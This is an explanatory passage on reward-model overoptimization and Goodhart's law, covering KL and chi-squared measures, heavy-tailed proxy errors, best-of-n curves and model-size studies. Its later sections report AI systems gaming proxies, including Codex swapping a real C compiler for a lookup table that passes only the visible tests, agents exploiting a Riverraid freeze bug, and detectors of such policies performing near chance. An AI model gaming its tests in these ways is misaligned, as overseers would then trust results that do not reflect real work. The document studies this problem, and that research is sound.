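π₀(y) × exp(proxy score / penalty weight).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. A larger base policy models human demonstrations better, so it is a better prior. The factor that rewards the proxy's mistakes depends only on the proxy, so it is the same for both policies. The main runs had no KL penalty, but in this experiment adding one had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so the researchers thought the explanation could apply to those runs too.

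This is evidence against the idea that a more capable policy automatically puts more pressure on its proxy. The evidence is weak because it covers only two policy sizes, and leogao called it "very preliminary". The comparison also holds KL fixed. The larger policy moved a shorter distance in the same number of reinforcement learning steps, so comparing the two policies at equal training time would mean comparing them at different KL distances.

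### Why equal distances can hide unequal optimization

KL gave smooth and predictable curves within each method, but reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that people should not use KL to compare how much optimization different algorithms do. OpenAI had similarly warned in its earlier explanation of KL that "not all nats are equal".

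Best-of-n and reinforcement learning accumulate KL in different ways. Best-of-n changes an output's probability only according to its rank on the proxy, so all of its KL goes toward selecting for the proxy score. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the last step produced, and the policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy's KL from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

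Changes that don't affect the score can add a lot of KL. Suppose an answer contains 20 words that can take either American or British spelling, and the base policy picks the British spelling 1 percent of the time, independently for each word. A policy that differs only in always picking the British spelling is 20 × ln 100, or 92 nats, away. If the proxy ignores spelling, this policy has moved nine times as far as the best of 60,000 draws without raising the proxy score.

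A targeted change can also be dangerous when the model stays very close to its starting point. Suppose a coding model deletes failing tests in one task in a million before training and one in a thousand afterward. The behavior has become a thousand times as common, but if nothing else has changed, the KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.006 nats.

The experiments with KL penalties point to a similar problem within reinforcement learning. At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. So policies trained by the same basic method had different proxy gaps at the same distance from the same base policy.

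A reader pointed out to Leo Gao that the penalized and unpenalized runs must be learning different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally. Gao guessed that the penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same distance from the starting model, and that something odd happens during the extra steps. However, the result was sensitive to training settings.

KL efficiency does not measure the quality of the proxy. Earlier theory found that best-of-n comes close to the highest reward available for a given KL, but Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that its effectiveness still depends critically on the quality of the proxy used for selection.

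When asked, leogao said the researchers had chosen KL over model size or the number of training episodes mostly because earlier work had used it to measure optimization in reinforcement learning.

### The proxy score as a measure

The paper's alternative is to measure optimization by the proxy score, since that is what the process is meant to raise. The gold scores from best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score than against distance from the starting model. Under this measure, spelling changes count as optimization only if the proxy rewards them.

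The match is still imperfect. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n did, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. Two methods with the same proxy score can therefore have gamed it to different degrees.

Scores from different proxies also can't be compared. A score of 1.5 from one reward model may not represent the same amount of optimization as 1.5 from another, and neither can be compared with passing 95 percent of tests. Rescaling the scores can't fully fix this, because some proxies are harder to raise than others. So the proxy score, like bits of optimization, can compare methods only on a single task.

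### When the farther policy games less

KL does not always give even a rough ranking of methods, because a method that can move farther from the base policy cannot always open a larger proxy gap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example. There are three possible outputs, all with a true reward of 0. The proxy gives 1 to the second output and 0 to the others, so the proxy gap is the probability of the second output. The base policy gives each output a probability of 1/3.

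| Policy | Probabilities | KL from base (nats) | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Far | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Near | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

One method can produce only the base and far policies, and another only the base and near policies. The first can move about 20 times as far from the base policy, but its largest gap is 1/3, compared with 0.4 for the second, because the far policy has moved away from the output that the proxy overrates.

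This shows that we can't rank how hard methods optimize a proxy by how far they can move from the base policy. It is weaker evidence against ranking them by how far they actually move, because an optimizer limited to the first method would stay at the base policy, where the proxy score is higher.

KL distance from the base doesn't depend on which outputs the proxy overrates. In a variation on the example, a policy with probabilities of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15 is exactly as far from the base as the far policy, but its proxy gap is 0.70 instead of 0.15.

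Wahi also works through a case in which an optimizer really does pursue the proxy. There are five outputs and two different proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi uses a simple model of changing a prompt, a limited control that can shift probability toward e or toward a, set to maximize the proxy score. Under proxy A, the policy moves 1.2 nats from the starting model, and the average true reward nearly doubles, from 0.31 to 0.60. Under proxy B, the policy moves only 0.44 nats, and the average true reward falls to 0.04.

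Best-of-n eventually does badly on both proxies, but under proxy A it first raises the true reward to 0.68, while under proxy B the true reward falls from the start.

KL does provide a limit on how much the proxy gap can change. Suppose the proxy's error on any output, meaning its score minus the true reward, always lies within a range of width M. Then

|change in proxy gap| ≤ M × √(KL / 2).

The proof has two steps. First, when probabilities shift, the average of a quantity with range M changes by at most M times the amount of probability moved. Second, Pinsker's inequality bounds that amount by √(KL/2). In the three-output example, M is 1, so the near policy's gap could have changed by at most 0.082, and it changed by 0.067.

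The limit stops being useful at 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 20 draws. At that distance the formula allows the average error to change by M, which is the most it can ever change. The limit also doesn't determine whether the true reward rises or falls, and it doesn't apply if the proxy's errors can be unlimited in size, as with heavy-tailed error.

The KL in this formula has to describe behavior. A short prompt edit can greatly change a model's outputs, so limiting edit length doesn't limit KL. Wahi reports on a production system in which an AI judge graded the system's reasoning. One prompt change that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

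### Coverage and chi-squared divergence

A reward model is usually most accurate on the kinds of output that the base policy often produces, because its training data came from there. It may be badly wrong about a rare output without this having much effect on its average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, therefore use a measure that grows quickly when a policy starts to favor outputs that used to be rare. They call it the coverage coefficient:

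C = Σ π(y) × (π(y) / π₀(y)).

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while C averages the ratio itself. C is 1 when the new policy matches the base policy, and it is higher when the base policy covers the new policy's outputs less well. Chi-squared divergence, in the form used here, is (C − 1)/2, so it contains the same information as C.

The reason for choosing this measure is a guarantee about errors. Let ε be the square root of the proxy's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs, which researchers can estimate if they can score a sample of those outputs accurately. Then the proxy's average absolute error on the new policy's outputs is at most

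ε × √C.

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product. It accounts for the proxy's initial accuracy, which the KL limit does not.

Suppose the proxy is right about everything except one output, which has a base probability of one in a million and which it overrates by 1. Then ε is 0.001. A policy that raises this output's probability to 1 percent and otherwise leaves the proportions alone has a KL of 0.08 nats and a C of about 101. The guarantee limits its average error to 0.01, which is almost exactly the error it has. A second policy drops outputs that make up half of the base policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest. Its KL is more than eight times as large, at 0.69 nats, but its C is only 2, and its average error can be no more than 0.0014. Ranking the two policies by C therefore gives the correct order of risk, which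 KL reverses.

The difference is also large for best-of-n. When there are no ties, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about half of n.

| Draws | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 512 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 |

Huang and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far the true reward falls short of a good reference policy's. The bound has two parts. One shrinks as the number of draws, n, grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows like ε√n, because more draws also turn up more of the proxy's rare mistakes. They also constructed cases in which the shortfall grows at about the rate ε√n, so the second part is not just an artifact of the proof.

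Optimizing with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score. With a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, the factor grows only linearly, and outputs below a certain score get zero probability.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) includes an example. A base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, 0.5 percent of the time, and otherwise gives a worthless answer. If a reward model learns from 100 comparisons, there is about a 13 percent chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then rate the wrong one higher.

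Suppose that happens and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. With a KL penalty, the optimized policy gives the bad rare answer 60 percent of the time, and average true reward falls from 0.255 to 0.20. With a chi-squared penalty, it gives that answer 3.5 percent of the time, and average true reward rises to 0.48. Doubling the weight of the KL penalty raises its average true reward to 0.42. The paper also gives a harder case in which no weight makes a KL penalty work well.

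The gains in practice have been less consistent. Huang, Block and colleagues built a sampling method around the chi-squared penalty and compared it with best-of-n, using up to 8,192 draws per question. One test used school mathematics problems and the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while the new method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the new method by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant.

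A chi-squared penalty can also be too strict. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that a strong penalty on rare outputs wastes good answers when high proxy scores are scarce and mostly deserved. For each prompt, their method measures how the highest proxy scores are spread out and uses this to choose a penalty between KL and chi-squared. In tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, it generally did better than methods that use the same penalty for every prompt.

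## When does more optimization of a proxy damage the true objective?

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) increased the amount of optimization in best-of-n while keeping the model and the proxy fixed. They used a 3-billion-parameter language model, with a learned reward model as the proxy and correct answers as the true objective. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 draws. On the harder reasoning problems of BigBench-Hard, it fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

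Whether more optimization of a proxy damages the true objective depends on the proxy's errors. The simplest kind of error never makes the true objective fall.

### Independent noise

Let the proxy score be U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the proxy's error. Suppose V and X are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances a and b. If someone selects an output with a score of u, how much of that score is true value? The possible ways to split u into a true value v and an error u − v have probabilities proportional to

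exp(−v²/2a) × exp(−(u − v)²/2b).

As a function of v, this product is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its average, is at

E[V | U = u] = u × a/(a + b).

When the true value and the error have equal variances, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true value, and the other half is error. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. For the highest-scoring of a million, the averages are 6.9 and 3.4. The gap between score and true value keeps widening, but the true value never falls. If the error's variance is nine times the true value's, true value still rises, but only by a tenth of the gain in score.

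This result relies on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose half of a model's answers are good (worth 1), half are bad (worth 0), and the proxy adds independent noise to each answer's worth. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is good, for three kinds of noise. The tails of Laplace noise shrink exponentially. The tails of Student's t noise, here with three degrees of freedom, shrink only as a power of the error's size, so huge errors are much more common than with Laplace noise.

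| Proxy score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a bad answer is worth 0, and the score is that value plus random error. A score of 100 then requires an error of 99 if the answer is good, or 100 if it is bad. If the error is normally distributed, an error of 100 is far less likely than an error of 99, so the answer is almost certainly good. If the error follows a Student's t distribution, the two errors are about equally likely, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the answer is good.

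*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for true values within a fixed range. As the number of draws grows, the average true value under best-of-n approaches its maximum with normal noise and levels off below the maximum with Laplace noise. With heavier-tailed noise, it eventually returns to the base policy's average. Independent heavy-tailed noise can therefore make the average true value rise and then fall, but in the long run the fall only cancels the gain and doesn't leave the average below the base policy's.

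### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that P(X > x) × exp(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether developers can prevent failures from such errors by keeping the KL divergence from the base policy small. They proved that small KL is not enough. If proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy π₀, then for any target M, however high, and any ε above zero, however small, some policy π has

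E[U] > M and KL(π ‖ π₀) < ε.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a very high score t and raise the chance of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, because those outputs all score above t. The cost in KL is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/P₀(U > t)),

where P₀ is the probability under the base policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as t increases.

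For example, suppose the base policy's chance of scoring above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, which makes its average score 2. A new policy scores above one million on one output in 100,000, instead of one in a trillion, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is about 22, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.00015 nats.

The true value gains almost nothing from such a change. Kwa and colleagues proved that when a quantity is light-tailed, a policy very close to the base policy can't raise its average by much. If V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed, there are policies for which

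E[U] → ∞ and KL → 0, while E[V] gains nothing over the base policy.

This doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. But the theorem shows only that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence.

Their result for light-tailed error is much more reassuring, but it does assume independence. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to

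π₀(y) × exp(V(y)/β) × exp(X(y)/β).

If V and X are independent under the base policy, the last factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy then selects for true value exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. If V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises its average without limit:

E[V] → ∞ as β → 0.

Kwa and colleagues state this result for light-tailed error in general, but it holds only if the tails are thinner than any exponential. With exponential tails, the factors above add up to infinity once the penalty is weak enough, so no ideal policy exists.

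They also considered another kind of optimization, accepting only outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold. With independent error, as the threshold rises, the average true value returns to where it began if the error's tail is heavy enough, but can grow without limit if the tail is thin enough. So tails matter for this kind of optimization too, not only for KL.

### Tests of actual reward models

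Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. They couldn't observe the errors directly, so they studied the distribution of scores. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

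Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored very highly. The highest-scoring string they found was extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model, but its average score would be less than 0.03 higher. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise notes that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments used artificially created heavy tails.

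If these models' errors were also independent of true value, harder optimization should not have caused the fall that Yu and colleagues measured or the fall in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, because text optimized for a high score may have features that raise the score but make the text worse. They also consider that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. That could explain the fall in gold scores, but not the fall that Yu and colleagues measured, because they used an open reward model. Dependence is the more plausible explanation, although a test of score distributions can't confirm it.

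### Errors that depend on quality

Suppose V and X are still normally distributed but have a covariance of c. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derived the share of each proxy gain that is true value:

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With equal variances and no covariance, this share is again one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, if the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point on average. Optimizing this proxy does harm from the first step. The true value can't rise first and then fall, because the relationship is a straight line.

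Errors can also be larger for bad outputs than for good ones, even if they average zero for both. In the example with good and bad answers, suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. An answer with a score of 2 then has a 67 percent chance of being good. At a score of 4, the chance is 14 percent, and at 6 it is below 0.1 percent. The highest scores come almost entirely from bad answers because good answers rarely have errors that large. A reward model might behave like this if its scores were reliable for sensible answers but erratic for nonsense.

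Gui and colleagues found in simulations that, with this kind of error, best-of-n could do worse than picking an output at random. In one such case, the proxy's overall ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes weak Goodhart, where excessive optimization is useless, from strong Goodhart, where it is harmful. It proves that when the error is independent of the true value, the error's tail determines which one occurs. The tail's role is more complicated when the two are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the true value is small. In their example, optimizing the proxy drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

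### The same method with two proxies

As Wahi points out, a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so using it for best-of-n can't do any harm. The harm from a proxy's errors depends on which outputs they move to the top of the ranking and how common those outputs are.

In Wahi's five-output example, proxy A overrates two rare outputs and proxy B overrates the most common one. Best-of-n picks a given output with probability Fⁿ − F′ⁿ, where F is the total base probability of all outputs that score no higher than it, including itself, and F′ is the same total without that output. Averaging the true rewards, weighted by these probabilities, gives the following results.

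| Draws | True reward, proxy A | True reward, proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With eight draws, the same method more than doubles the true reward under one proxy and nearly eliminates it under the other, even though the base policy, true rewards and number of draws are identical. Wahi also optimized the policy with a gradually weaker KL penalty and found the same pattern. True reward peaked at about 0.67 under proxy A before falling to 0.40, while under proxy B it fell from the start.

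Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible curves for true reward as optimization increases:

- it keeps rising;
- it rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking;
- it falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- it falls from the start.

The shape depends on how true reward varies with an output's rank on the proxy. Let u be that rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let q(u) be the average true reward at that rank. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

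∫₀¹ q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest ranks. For both of Wahi's proxies, true reward rises with rank and then drops. Under proxy A, the drop affects only the top 4 percent of outputs, so a few extra draws increase the expected true reward. Under proxy B, it affects the whole top half, and even a second draw lowers the expected true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward. This is correct only if q turns at most once. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if they fall between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the ranking or in the top 0.01 percent, and 0 otherwise. Average true reward starts at 0.49 with one draw, rises to 0.93 at six draws, falls to 0.06 at 500 and climbs to 0.99 at 50,000. Gui and colleagues prove a general result, that the best-of-n curve can't have more turns than q.

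They also proved that if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their average true rewards under best-of-n differ by at most nδ times the range of true rewards. A flaw confined to the top millionth changes the result by at most 0.1 percent of the range at 1,000 draws, but it can largely determine the result at several million. A test with few draws can therefore miss such a flaw, and a curve that is still rising at the end of an experiment may fall later.

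In existing data, more optimization of a proxy does not always damage the true objective. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. They also had a reward model score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, with and without the question. When the model was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at 64 draws, with no statistically clear fall afterward. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four draws and was 6 percentage points lower by 256.

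### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes that all draw on limited resources, and a proxy that depends on only some of those attributes. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

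The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the true objective is the sum of these four values. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the four values' squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being start at 6, for a total of 16, and none can go below zero. Raising revenue and engagement helps at first, and a path that brings all four attributes to 5 reaches the best possible total, 20. But the proxy can keep rising until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 5, the same optimization would end at 20.

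The loss can be much larger in other versions of the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough and that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The theorem applies to every algorithm that keeps approaching the proxy's maximum, whether by brute force or clever planning. But if the optimizer has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, and the proxy values the rest correctly, every increase in the proxy also increases true utility.

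### The geometry of rise and fall

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about sets of policies that allow small changes in every direction. On such a set, a proxy that doesn't rank all policies equally must either rank them exactly as the true objective does or reverse the order of at least one pair. This supports the premise that every practical proxy departs from the true objective somewhere, but it doesn't show that optimization will ever move from the better policy of the pair to the worse one.

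Some errors in the proxy only slow progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that if a bad output gets a mediocre proxy score, training may stall near that output before moving on to a better one.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why further optimization of a proxy sometimes damages the true objective. In environments with a finite number of states and actions, it represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Every policy is then a point in a region with flat walls. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's expected reward measures how far its point lies in that direction.

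Optimizing a proxy can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. For example, let each policy be a point (x, y), with a true reward of y and a proxy reward of x + y. The directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Optimizing the proxy from (0, 0) moves the policy diagonally, raising both rewards, until it reaches the boundary of the possible policies at (1.33, 1.33). Further optimization moves it along this straight boundary to a corner at (4, 0), which raises the proxy reward from 2.67 to 4 but lowers the true reward from 1.33 to 0.

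Each time optimization hits a wall, it changes direction, and the new direction may lead away from the true objective. The proxy also rises more slowly per unit of distance after each turn. Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this slowdown. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, optimization should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward)/(distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

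In the example, the right-hand side is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the diagonal but only 0.45 along the wall, so the rule stops optimization at the wall, where the true reward peaks. If θ were 15 degrees, the right-hand side would be 0.37 and optimization would continue along the wall, which would be safe because any true reward within 15 degrees of this proxy also rises in that direction.

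Karwowski and colleagues tested this account in small environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems, using proxies that mixed the true reward with another random reward. They raised optimization pressure by making policies progressively less random. True reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems fail.

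The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy would begin to fall. It also requires an upper limit on that angle. If the true objective lies farther from the proxy than the designers assumed, optimization can still continue past the point where the true reward peaks.

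## Do larger models game proxies more than smaller ones?

Pan and colleagues define a larger network as a stronger optimizer because it can represent more policies. They also count more training steps, finer actions and better observations as sources of strength.

### What a larger set of policies guarantees

Wahi proves a short result about such sets. If every policy in set A also belongs to set B, then

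largest proxy gap in A ≤ largest proxy gap in B.

The result follows because the policy with the largest gap in A is also in B. A wide network can reproduce a narrower one of the same design with its extra connections set to zero, so the result applies to that pair. But two language models with different designs may each represent policies that the other can't, in which case the result doesn't apply, even if one has ten times as many parameters.

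The other three quantities need similar care. An agent that must round its acceleration to a multiple of 0.5 can do everything an agent restricted to whole numbers can. One restricted to multiples of 0.4 has finer control than the whole-number agent, but it can't choose 1. Training steps change which policies training has reached, but not which ones the network can represent.

Even when the result applies, it concerns the worst policy in a set, whereas training is a search for the policy with the highest proxy score. In this invented example, each network can represent everything the smaller ones can.

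| Network | Policy it adds (proxy score, true score) | Largest gap available | Gap of the highest-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary (3, 3) and crude exploit (5, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | Skilled (8, 8) | 4 | 0 |
| Large | Subtle exploit (9, 1) | 8 | 8 |

The largest available gap never shrinks, as Wahi's result requires. But if training always finds the highest-scoring policy, the medium network does the task properly while the small and large ones exploit the proxy. Training may also miss the highest-scoring policy. Wahi notes that a search over a larger set can fail to find something a more structured method finds quickly.

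### Nine proxies in four simulated environments

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic test of model size. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments, trained agents on them by reinforcement learning, and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The agents drove some of the cars on a highway, set social distancing rules for a city during the COVID epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

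| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No |
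| Epidemic | Ignores political costs | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Counts medical risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

The clearest case of gaming involved cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, but it also raised average commute time, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

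Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition. Past a certain model size, proxy reward rose quickly and true reward dropped. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller agents would not have predicted every failure. This finding is a problem for the continuum claim, which treats weak systems as evidence about strong ones.

Some of the other falls in true reward look less like gaming. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. True reward fell because strict rules are unpopular when infections aren't visible, and the proxy didn't account for politics. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At Pan and colleagues' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the larger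 networks' treatment cost more overall, though a patient who cared mainly about safety would have preferred it.

The researchers also varied the other three components of their definition, each in one environment. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, and true reward rose at first and then fell. Enlarging the network under a proxy with this flaw had not lowered true reward, so training time and network size, both components of "optimization power", had different effects in the same game.

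In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and true reward fell slightly with no clear change in proxy reward. Neither change made the agent a stronger optimizer by Yudkowsky's measure, which depends only on how high the result ranks on the proxy.

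Riverraid also provides the best counterexample to the claim that larger models simply game proxies more. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score, which comes partly from shooting things. Larger networks shot less but steered better and survived much longer, so they collected points for passing checkpoints and did better on both measures. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

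In most of the environments, gaming occurred even though the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, so checking the correlation in advance would not have exposed the bad proxies. Only the average-speed proxy in the merging task had a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by measuring how far a policy's actions were from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

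### Coding agents and held-out tests

Results for coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, seem to point the other way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent got a written specification and a set of visible tests, and its finished program was then run on held-out tests that the agent had never seen.

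The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test uses all three in one query. The specification requires features to work in combination, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

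Nearly all the models had close to perfect visible scores, but stronger models passed more held-out tests, so their gaps were smaller, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. MMLU measures general ability rather than size, and the models also differed in their training and in the software that ran them.

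The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some short programs have difficult interactions and some long ones divide easily into parts.

More search didn't reliably reduce the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero as agents made more revisions, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew. The effect of the search method depended on the agent. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three methods tested. OpenAI's Codex passed more held-out tests with AIDE, which explores several branches of revisions, than with the other two methods. But AIDE gave the open-source agent OpenCode its largest gap.

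In one run, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose this exploit over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

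Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect in earlier work on GPU code. After 10 steps of optimization, the share of tasks with a better score on an isolated speed test was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement in training speed. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

### Gaming or poor engineering?

A failed held-out test doesn't show why a program failed. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but honest mistakes could produce both of their main trends. Suppose every feature works by itself, but each pair of features has an independent 10 percent chance of not working together. A test that combines three features involves three pairs, so the program passes with a probability of 0.9³, or 73 percent, and the gap is 27 points. If a better programmer reduces the chance of failure for each pair to 2 percent, the gap is only 6 points.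 If the test combines six features, it involves 15 pairs, and the weaker programmer's gap grows to 79 points.

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, agents had written separate code for each feature with no shared structure. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones because its grouping code didn't handle columns that came from joined tables. The researchers say the agent was not deliberately hacking the reward.

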